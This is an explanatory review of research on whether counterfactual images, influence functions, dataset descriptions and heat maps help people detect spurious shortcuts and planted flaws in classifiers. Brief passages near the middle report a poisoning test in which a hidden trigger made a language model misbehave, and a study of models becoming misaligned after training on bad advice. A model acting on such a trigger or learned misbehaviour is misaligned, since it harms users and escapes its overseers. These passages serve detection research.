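A counterfactual shows that an attribute is irrelevant by leaving it unchanged, so even a small unwanted change undermines the evidence. Participants could not tell whether a slight change was a side effect of the method or a sign that the attribute weakly influenced the network. The sorted grid avoids this problem because backgrounds of every colour appear in every column, which is good evidence that the background does not matter.

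Their mistake was also partly reasonable, because changing the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, though not in a consistent direction. Since the question had only two possible answers, this counted as no reliance.

People who rank attributes by how much they change in counterfactuals can overestimate an attribute's influence. The counterfactuals changed shape more than colour, although the network relied more on colour. Shape may have changed more because leg position and shape go together in the training images, so a realistic image of a clear Stretchy usually has rounded blocks.

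### Naming a feature is not rejecting a model

This experiment measured whether people understood one biased network. It included no unbiased network for comparison, so it did not test whether people can tell a flawed model from a sound one. The questions also named all five attributes, so participants did not have to think of colour unprompted, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would.

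Sixt and colleagues chose this task partly because participants in their pilot studies, when asked whether a model was fit for deployment, approved it even if they knew it was biased. This is understandable with invented animals, because nobody is harmed by a bias toward red Stretchies. Still, the pilot result means that a high score for naming the right features is weak evidence that people would reject the model.

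### Dermatologists examine five skin classifiers

Doctors know which signs of disease a classifier should use, so they can judge a strange change in a counterfactual image better than a crowdworker can. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues used this expertise to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, two were reproductions of well-known classifiers, and one was an early version of a product later approved for use in Europe.

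The counterfactuals came from a generative adversarial network. One part, the generator, takes a photograph and a target prediction, and is trained to alter the photograph so that the classifier gives that prediction. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic changes. The generator is also trained so that a second pass through it can restore the original photograph.

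As one of two precautions against unwanted changes, DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare generated images with real images of every kind. In an earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared them only with real images that had received the same prediction. If images classified as malignant often contained a ruler, the generator might then learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them.

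They also showed the doctors two altered versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Any change that the generator makes to every image, such as a slight blur, appears in both versions, so it does not look like a difference between them. This does not help when an unwanted change varies with the prediction. The Two4Two participants also compared only altered versions of each animal, and some still misread the slight shift in the background.

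Two dermatologists compared image pairs made from 192 photographs for each classifier. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version that classifier had called malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, and DeGrave and colleagues later grouped these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could choose from or add to. This task is harder and more realistic than judging five named attributes.

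The most common difference for all five classifiers was how dark the lesion was. Dermatologists use this sign too, and darker lesions generally made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma. But the doctors also found differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and how pink it looked. Some of these made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats these background features as common signs of melanoma.

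### How much of the audit was checked

DeGrave and colleagues directly tested only the finding about pink tints. They shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images with a formula instead of the generator and reran each classifier. The results agreed with what the doctors had seen. For example, pinker images received more benign predictions from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from the app Scanoma. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

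This is strong evidence that tint affects these classifiers, because the check changes tint by a known amount and does not depend on how anyone reads the counterfactuals. Most of the other findings had no such check, because there was no reliable way to alter a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the image. The study therefore cannot show how many of the reported features were false alarms, or what the doctors missed.

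One unresolved finding concerns skin tone, a protected attribute. In photographs taken without a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, the version classified as malignant often had darker skin around the lesion. This was most noticeable for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The classifiers might be responding to skin tone itself or to lighting and camera settings, which the generator may have changed along with skin tone. DeGrave and colleagues consider either possibility worrying because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

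The doctors also had no sorted images or heat maps for comparison. DeGrave and colleagues think that heat maps would have missed most of these features, which is plausible but untested. They also argue that real images classified as benign and malignant may differ in ways the classifier doesn't use. They are right, but the Two4Two participants did nearly as well with sorted images as with counterfactuals. Real photographs vary in many more ways than the Two4Two images, so sorting may well work worse in dermatology.

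### Eyeliner and collarbones

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar project at Google, which covered eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The project's generator, StylEx, learns to reproduce images in a way that preserves the classifier's predictions. A program then changes one learned visual attribute at a time and keeps those that most affect the classifier's predictions. This is close to a sensitivity explanation for images, except that nobody names the attributes in advance. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and others works out what they mean.

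In tasks where doctors already knew some of the relevant signs, StylEx found several of them, such as the spoke-like opacities of a cataract and an enlarged left ventricle in abnormal chest X-rays. The method can therefore recover real signals, but measuring how often it presents an irrelevant change as important would require attributes known not to affect the classifier.

The panel also interpreted two attributes that reflected people's circumstances more than their bodies. A classifier that estimates blood haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave lower predictions when eyeliner was thicker. Women wear more make-up and tend to have lower haemoglobin than men, so eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex. Such a classifier could do well on test data from the same population and still be wrong about women who wear no make-up.

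Many participants in the loan experiment failed to make this kind of inference about women's colleges. The panel had specialist knowledge and time to discuss each attribute, but Lang and Cole-Lewis do not compare its conclusions with those of people working alone.

The other attribute was the apparent position of the collarbones. Changing it affected the output of a classifier that predicts a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. Collarbones look different depending on whether the X-rays pass through a standing patient from back to front or a patient in bed from front to back. Lang and Cole-Lewis found that the proportions of racial groups in the data differed between the two views, in the direction expected from the counterfactuals.

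That check makes the explanation much more credible, but it tests the dataset, not the classifier. A more direct test would be to balance the racial groups within each view, retrain the classifier and see whether the collarbones still affected its predictions. Lang and Cole-Lewis describe the attributes as hypotheses for further investigation, not as proof of cause and effect.

### What newer methods improve

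Many recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic images by removing noise in small steps. They generally produce better images than adversarial networks and are more stable to train. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, on diffusion counterfactuals for retinal scans, reports that experts found the images realistic. But realism doesn't necessarily make an image a better explanation of the classifier. A change can look natural without affecting the prediction, and its realism may then make people more likely to believe, wrongly, that the classifier relies on the changed feature.

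Some methods for removing unwanted changes from counterfactual images could also hide a classifier's reliance on spurious features. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a program to separate features that determine the label from spurious ones, and penalise counterfactuals that change the spurious ones. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on these features, but argue that changing them rarely gives people a meaningful explanation. This approach may be reasonable for someone who wants to know what distinguishes two kinds of object, but it is the wrong choice for checking whether a classifier uses hospital tags, because it is designed to keep the tag unchanged even when the tag decides the prediction.

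Changing one property at a time is safer. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single step along the classifier's weights often changes several at once. If most blond people in the training photographs are women wearing make-up, a step towards "blond" may change hair, gender and make-up together. A reader then cannot tell which change would have been enough to alter the classifier's prediction.

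The DiDAE method starts with a dictionary of directions in the features of a large pretrained network. It moves an image along one direction, staying within the range found in real data, and a diffusion model generates the resulting image. When the program ranks directions, it runs the actual classifier on the new image. It counts a flip only if the decision changes and a second measurement confirms that the intended feature moved the right way.

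This check made a large difference in a test with a planted flaw. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats using images in which jets of water revealed the correct class. A calculation on the features alone predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction and 309 for another direction, which an automatic labelling program had named "hertfordshire". After the full check, 92 flips remained for the water-jet direction and 4 for the other.

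The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, in a classifier for freight and passenger railway carriages. The classifier labelled an empty track as a freight car. However, many of these counterfactuals changed the whole scene, so viewers still have to work out which change matters.

DiDAE is also much faster than several methods that search for each counterfactual separately. On simple synthetic images, it made about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for those methods. This makes it practical to examine many images, which helps if a flaw affects only a few predictions. The counterfactuals can also help to repair a classifier automatically. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found this approach the most consistently effective of those they compared.

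### Have people used the newer images to find a bias?

There is less evidence from people than technical evidence. In the boat and railway tests, the study's first author, who knew about the planted water jets, decided which directions were spurious. It is therefore unclear whether someone who did not know about the shortcut would recognise it. Bender and colleagues propose a blinded study of unselected counterfactuals as future work.

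Three pathologists examined diffusion counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). One classifier predicted a genetic marker of bowel cancer from stained tissue. For this classifier, the pathologists looked at 52 series of images, each changing gradually towards the opposite prediction, and marked which features were present at each end. They saw changes, such as the loss of orderly glands, that fit what doctors know about the marker.

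Many of the images also changed colour, in ways that reflected differences between the hospitals that had supplied the tissue. To measure the effect of these changes, Žigutytė and colleagues made hybrid images that combined the original tissue structure with the counterfactual's staining, and vice versa. When the counterfactuals pushed the prediction towards the marker, the classifier's score rose by a median of 8.9, with tissue structure contributing 7.4 and staining 1.1. Unlike the Two4Two participants, readers therefore have an estimate of how much a visible change affected the score, although it is only approximate because the program that transfers staining is imperfect.

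Nobody had planted a flaw in the classifier, and the pathologists chose from a prepared list of tissue features relevant to the diagnosis. Their answers therefore do not show whether pathologists can detect a flawed classifier, or whether they would have recognised the hospital colours as a problem without help.

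## Do influential training examples reveal what a model learned by mistake?

A counterfactual image can show that a classifier reacts to the colour of a tissue stain, but not where it learned to do so. Researchers hope that explanations that identify influential training examples can reveal the source.

### What if one example were missing?

The obvious way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, train the model again and see how the prediction changes. Repeating this for every example is usually far too expensive, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted an older statistical technique, the influence function, which estimates the result without retraining:

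I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training example, and z_test is the case whose prediction someone wants to explain.
- θ stands for the trained model's parameters, such as its weights.
- L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about an example.
- ∇L is the gradient, which says how the loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. The superscript T just turns the list of numbers on its side so that the multiplication works.
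- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Giving z slightly more weight in training moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying this by the loss gradient for z_test gives I, the effect on the loss for z_test. Removing one of *n* examples is the same as reducing its weight by 1/*n*, so it changes that loss by about −I/*n*.

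Suppose a model predicts the length of a hospital stay, in days, as θ times the severity of the illness. The loss is half the squared error. The model learns from three patients, A, B and C, and the best fit to their stays is θ = 2. A new patient with severity 2 stays for 5 days. The model predicted 4, so the loss is 0.5.

The gradient for the new patient is −2, and H is the average squared severity, (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. The gradient for B is also −2, so B's influence is −(−2) × ½ × (−2) = −2. Removing B should therefore raise the loss by 2/3.

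| Patient removed | Severity | Days in hospital | Gradient | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −2 | +0.67 | +1.12 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes, because removing one patient out of three is a large change. With thousands of patients, the estimates would be much more accurate for a model this simple.

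### The nearest example may have no influence

A has the same severity as the new patient, so a nearest-neighbour search would return A. But A has no influence, because the model fits A perfectly and would learn the same θ without it.

Koh and Liang describe two ways influence differs from similarity. Examples that the model fits badly have more influence, so outliers can dominate the list of most influential examples. An example also has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on few other examples.

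An influential training example need not resemble the case being explained. When Koh and Liang examined a neural network that had correctly recognised a fish, some of the training images most helpful to that prediction were photographs of dogs. This explanation may be accurate, but it is hard to see what a reader should conclude from it.

Koh and Liang's most convincing example of finding a flaw concerns hospital readmissions. The training data described 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data.

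For one of these wrong predictions, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights would not have made the problem obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

This flaw was easy to trace because Koh and Liang started from a prediction they knew was wrong, and only four training examples were responsible. A hospital tag that appears on thousands of X-rays is harder to trace, because removing any one X-ray changes little when the model can learn the same thing from the others. Koh and Liang leave open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients from one hospital.

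### Does the list contain the right examples?

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of a deep network. Retraining the network from a different random start can produce very different parameters with a similar loss, and H may have no inverse without a small correction called damping. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for an image network with only 2,616 parameters.

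Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends. They trained small networks on a dataset of flower measurements and compared the estimated ranking of influential examples with the ranking from retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.508 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. Someone who sees only the list of examples can't tell how closely it matches the ranking from retraining.

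Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that most of the mismatch arises because influence functions and retraining from scratch measure different things. Retraining changes a network for reasons unrelated to the missing example, such as a new random start or a longer training run. They found that influence functions give a good estimate of how the network would change if it lost the example but otherwise kept its predictions close to the current ones.

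This is a good reply for anyone examining one particular network, because a retrained network may have different flaws. But it makes the list harder to explain, since the scores no longer mean quite "the prediction would change this much if the example were missing."

Newer methods add up an example's effects over the course of training. They avoid some of these assumptions but can introduce others, for instance by using a formula that does not match the optimiser (the rule that updated the parameters). *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) proposes corrections and warns that people already use these methods without knowing how large the errors are.

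Researchers can also plant bad examples and count how many a method finds. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) planted examples with wrong labels. For one misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training examples were mislabelled. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten were, and some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artifacts instead. These are single cases, but they show that the examples can be much harder for a reader to interpret when they are medical images.

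The results for language models are mixed too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which 5% of 5,000 training examples taught a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Gradient-based methods, including influence functions, consistently did poorly at finding these examples. A method that also uses the model's internal representations found nearly all of them.

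### Five hands with the same tag

Even a perfect ranking leaves the reader with two tasks: noticing what the examples have in common, and recognising that it should not matter.

A model that sorts X-rays of hands into age groups might learn that one hospital's tag means "aged 10 to 12". If someone checks its correct prediction for an 11-year-old from that hospital, the five most influential training images might all show the hands of children aged 10 to 12. Most people would expect this from a good model, and the bones look similar, so the list would be reassuring even though all five images also have the tag in one corner.

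A reader who notices the tag still can't conclude much without knowing how common it is. Suppose 90% of the training images in this age group have it. If a sound model's list is like a random draw from the group, all five images will have the tag with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even if the flawed model always produces five tagged images, seeing them multiplies the odds of a flaw by only about 1.7. If only 10% of the group had the tag, five tagged images would be very strong evidence, because a random draw would produce them once in 100,000 lists.

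This is a serious weakness because people are most likely to see tagged images on a sound model's list when almost every image in one class has the tag, which is also when a model can gain a lot by learning the tag.

A wrong prediction is more informative. If the model puts a tagged X-ray of an adult hand in the 10-to-12 group, the training images that most influenced the prediction will probably be tagged X-rays of children. These don't look like the adult hand, so the reader has a reason to look for another similarity. But someone has to find such an X-ray first, and ordinary test data from the same hospitals may contain few of them.

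Software can make the tag easier to notice by highlighting the part of each training image that influenced the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) presents a method that links a prediction to specific regions of training images. In their experiments, the method revealed shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed, in which the model relied on small patches of the images. Readers must still know enough about X-rays to recognise that a highlighted tag is irrelevant.

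### Sentences that share too many words

Text classifiers are a good test of influential examples because some of their shortcuts depend on a relation between words rather than on any single word. In one standard task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often learn to answer yes when the second sentence mostly repeats words from the first. Highlighting individual words reveals little about this shortcut, just as a heat map reveals little about whether an image classifier uses an animal's colour or its shape.

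*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) studied this shortcut in BERT, a widely used language model. To check the influence scores, the researchers first removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 11.6%, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. This supports using the scores to identify large groups of influential examples, but it is weaker evidence that they rank the top five correctly.

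In one case, the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training examples that most supported this answer were pairs of sentences with many words in common, including "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. None had anything to do with offices, or with active and passive verbs. This suggests that the model may have reached the right answer by relying on word overlap rather than meaning.

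Han and colleagues then plotted every training example's influence against its word overlap and fitted a curve. The curve's coefficient is large when high-overlap examples are concentrated among those that most strongly support the prediction and those that most strongly oppose it. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for test sentences designed to expose the shortcut and 0.00065 for ordinary ones, so the model seems to rely on overlap less in ordinary text.

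Han and colleagues knew what to look for because earlier research had identified word overlap as a likely shortcut. They warn that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it. The tagged X-rays show why it is not sufficient. "Necessary" is a little strong too, because an inaccurate ranking could leave out the relevant examples.

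### Nine students look for planted words

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) examined the training tweets that most influenced a hate-speech classifier's mistakes and could not identify anything unusual in them.

They then combined the list with a feature attribution. Their method finds the influential training examples, calculates which words in each contributed most to its influence, and either highlights those words or counts which ones keep appearing. For the hate-speech classifier, the method identified words including "white" and "trash", as well as the exclamation mark. Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

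The classifier clearly uses these words, but it is less clear whether it should. Reacting to "white" and "trash" together may be sensible because the pair forms an insult, while reacting to every "white" is not. Software can highlight the word, but a person has to judge whether the classifier is using it sensibly.

Influential examples were more useful on their own for a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". Changing the wording to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed. The shared pattern was probably easier to see because it was in a short question.

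Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted words in film reviews to test whether other people could use these explanations. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into almost every positive training review, so that the adjectives predicted a positive label. Other versions used first names or pronouns. In the test reviews, the words did not predict the label.

Nine graduate students with experience with similar models each completed three tasks, one with each kind of explanation. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and tried to identify the planted words. They could also write their own reviews and see what the model predicted.

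| Explanation | Average accuracy in identifying planted words | Reviews tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution for the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With training reviews alone, most students gave up early. In the version with adjectives, nearly every positive training review they saw must have contained a planted word, but it was one ordinary word in a long text. Highlighting helped because it showed them where to look, and it may also have given them ideas to test on the model.

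Nine people are too few to show that the combination is better than ordinary feature attribution. Both did much better than the plain list, which fits what the students did. However, even the better methods may be less useful in practice than they looked in this study, because it measured how well people could name a flaw they had been told to expect. The instructions explained that the flaw was a link between particular words and the label, every model had such a flaw, and the model had misclassified every review.

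### When nobody can say what the examples share

Specialists with plenty of time can also fail to explain why particular training examples are influential. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies language models that become misaligned (behaving in harmful or unintended ways) after training on bad advice. The researchers used influence scores to identify training examples that raised or lowered the rate of misalignment, but they found no convincing account of what made those examples special.

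The researchers scored the examples for traits such as how wrong and how assertive the advice was. These traits correlated somewhat with influence, but choosing training data by trait worked less well than choosing it by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models. A developer could still use the influence scores to filter the data without understanding them, but would not learn what the model had picked up.

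In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), practitioners from several high-risk fields generally liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data, although end users and developers had different priorities. Their interest does not show that these explanations work, and *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) criticises the field for starting from available techniques instead of users' needs.

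Some researchers now use a language model in place of a human reader. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a faster way to find influential examples, used one to judge whether the top example was useful for human inspection, with 1,000 queries per model. The paper acknowledges that this measures how relevant the text is to the query, not whether the example influenced the answer. For detecting flaws, the test may even reward the wrong thing, since the children's X-rays with the tag would look highly relevant to an X-ray of another child.

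### Describing all the training data

A reader who knew that 90% of an age group's X-rays had a tag could better interpret the list of five. That kind of information comes from a description of the whole dataset. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested descriptions of how people collected and labelled the data, who is represented in it, and what problems it has.

Their 27 participants read descriptions of four systems. Two descriptions contained red flags, such as unbalanced demographics, small samples and earlier problems with the data, while the other two indicated fairly balanced data. Participants gave the systems with red flags a median fairness score of 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28, compared with 22.5 for the others. Trust was also lower, at 26.5 compared with 31 on a scale from 6 to 42. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

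This result could reflect people's views of what the systems were for, rather than an ability to tell worse systems from better ones. The red flags were always in the training data for bail decisions and facial expression recognition, while university admissions and speech recognition always had balanced data. Some people may distrust an algorithm that recommends bail decisions whatever its training data, and the study had no group without explanations to measure that effect. Swapping the descriptions between systems for half of the participants would have solved the problem.

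The descriptions also covered the data, not the trained model. One participant saw that most applicants in the admissions data came from Canada and expected the model to favour Canadians. That suspicion is reasonable, but the model might ignore nationality or even favour another group. Data with perfectly balanced demographics could also still contain a hospital tag or a loan officer's biased decisions. Five of the 27 people said that the mere presence of an explanation made them trust the systems more, so a well-written description could lead some people to trust a flawed system more.

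The format of an explanation may affect which problems people find. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), Anik's summary of a study with 39 people, compares presenting facts about a hiring tool's training data as a continuous story with letting participants choose questions and read the answers. Both formats contained the same facts. Participants who chose questions wrote more precise criticisms, but they investigated only what they already suspected and missed other issues. Story readers made more connections between problems. If this holds up, letting people choose what to read is a poor way to reveal a flaw they don't already suspect.

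In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), people preferred detailed descriptions to summaries, even though the detailed ones took more mental effort. With the detailed descriptions, they also felt they understood the systems better and rated them as fairer and more trustworthy.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, warn that this feeling may exceed people's actual understanding. They asked the study's 32 participants to name each system's strengths and weaknesses, but found the answers hard to grade because people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same facts. Planting a flaw in a system would have given them at least one answer they could grade as right or wrong.

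## Can explanations reveal a flaw that nobody suspects?

In most of the experiments so far, people had a good idea of what might be wrong. The students who looked for planted words knew that certain words predicted the label, and the people who judged the bail models were asked about race. Someone who checks a new model before a hospital or bank uses it often has no such hint. Much of the hope that explanations can help without one comes from an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies.

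### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a feature attribution method. For an image, LIME hides different combinations of patches, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple additive model to the results. The explanation shows the patches that contributed most to the prediction.

To test whether explanations could reveal a flaw to people, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

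The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

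| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This looks like good evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected flaw, but the design favored the explanations. Every student looked at the photographs twice, and there was no comparison group that looked again without explanations. Hearing the same questions again may also have suggested to the students that they had missed something. The two mistakes were a strong hint too, and 12 students had thought of the snow before seeing any explanation. The classifier would make few such mistakes on test photographs from the same source as the training data, because nearly every wolf would be standing in snow. The study also had no sound classifier for comparison, so some of the lost trust could be general suspicion.

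A less famous experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence. It used two classifiers that decide whether a text is about Christianity or atheism. One was trained on newsgroup posts full of accidental clues, such as header information and authors' names. The other was trained on the same posts with many of these clues removed. The first was more accurate on other newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%).

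Crowdworkers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. The explanations covered six documents, with up to six highlighted words in each. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each, and each version combined one of two explanation methods with one of two ways of choosing the documents. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four. They did best with LIME and a program that chose documents to cover a wide range of important words.

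These workers had to tell a badly flawed model from a less flawed one, and test accuracy would have misled them. But they knew one of the two was better, a big hint that an engineer with a single model does not get. Words are also easier to judge than patches of an image. Anyone can see that a person's name is a poor reason to classify a post as Christian, but judging whether a bright patch on an X-ray matters takes some medical knowledge.

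### Captions under taxis

A year later, a test of heat maps gave a much less encouraging result. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. In one training set the word always named the object, and in others a random word sometimes replaced it. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether its accuracy stayed high, which would show that it was using the picture.

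Fifty crowdworkers each looked at heat maps from one network and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. They got the right answer from the heat maps only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Some of these errors were false alarms. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but people thought one of them relied more on the caption. The questions had mentioned the caption, so people knew what to look for and still did badly.

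The same paper introduced TCAV, a concept explanation that works like the test for career breaks in the lender's network. A program trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activity for images with a concept, such as stripes, from its activity for other images. The classifier's weights give a direction, *v*. For each image *x* of a class, such as zebras, the program then calculates

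S(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where *f*(*x*) is the activity in one layer of the network and *h* turns that activity into the score for "zebra". If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had learned about captions, but this comparison didn't require anyone to interpret the scores. Kim and colleagues also used TCAV to show that a widely used network associated aprons with women, but they found this only because they had decided to test a "female" concept.

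People may also fail to act on a heat map that is correct. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the heat maps of the classifier that had learned to recognise sky and bamboo highlighted the background. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

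| Heat map | Median rating of the normal model | Median rating of the model with the background flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that participants relied mainly on the predictions and did not convincingly reject this model. That seems a little harsh, because with two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower for the flawed model, and most people said that its heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. However, the experiment had no group that saw only the predictions, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the heat maps. A background also fills most of a photograph, so it is much easier to notice than a small tag.

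### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study specifically to compare known and unknown flaws. They used X-rays of hands, sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees, sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a flaw, they altered the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, in one of three ways:

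- They added a hospital tag with the letters "MGH".
- They added a pair of vertical stripes.
- They blurred the background, which is much harder to see.

Their check that a model really used the signal, which counts how often adding it changes the prediction, gives a spurious score:

SC = P( *f*(*x* + *s*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *x* is an image without the signal, *x* + *s* is the same image with the signal added, *f* gives the predicted class, and *j* is the class that had the signal in training. For example, if adding a tag to 100 untagged X-rays from other age groups changes a model's prediction to "before puberty" for 90 of them, the model scores 0.90. Flawed models had to score above 0.85 and sound models below 0.1.

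These thresholds make the answers clear, but they exclude every model between 0.1 and 0.85. A real model that changes its prediction for a third of tagged X-rays could do a lot of harm, and its flaw would probably be harder to find than the flaws in this study.

### Sound models that seem to use the tag

Adebayo and colleagues first compared heat maps by computer, using an index of visual similarity. It is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it for three measures:

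- **Known signal:** how closely the flawed model's heat map for a tagged image matches an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the flawed and sound models' heat maps are for an image without the tag. A high value is bad, because nothing would alert a person to the flaw.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' heat maps are for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the sound model would seem to use the tag as well.

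The last column of the table gives a second version of the false-alarm measure, which compares the sound model's heat map with the ideal map. All values are for hand X-rays and the tag.

| Heat map | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound model and ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
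| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The gradient method shows how much a tiny change in each pixel changes the output, and the other three are variations on it. All four highlighted the tag fairly well when the model used it. They did not work for the blur, where known-signal values for hand X-rays were 0.13 to 0.21.

The false alarms are a more serious problem. With the gradient method, the flawed model's heat map had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map, and the sound model's had a similarity of 0.56. In the dog photographs, the sound model's map was even closer to the ideal (0.76) than the flawed model's (0.71). Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns little about whether the model uses it.

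A milder version of this occurs with sound recordings. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the training data of a model that recognises emotions in speech. Their explanations located the coughs very well (AUC 0.92). They concluded that this would expose the flaw to a developer who did not know about it, but they inferred this from the highlighting and did not test it with developers. In their example, the explanation of the model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance.

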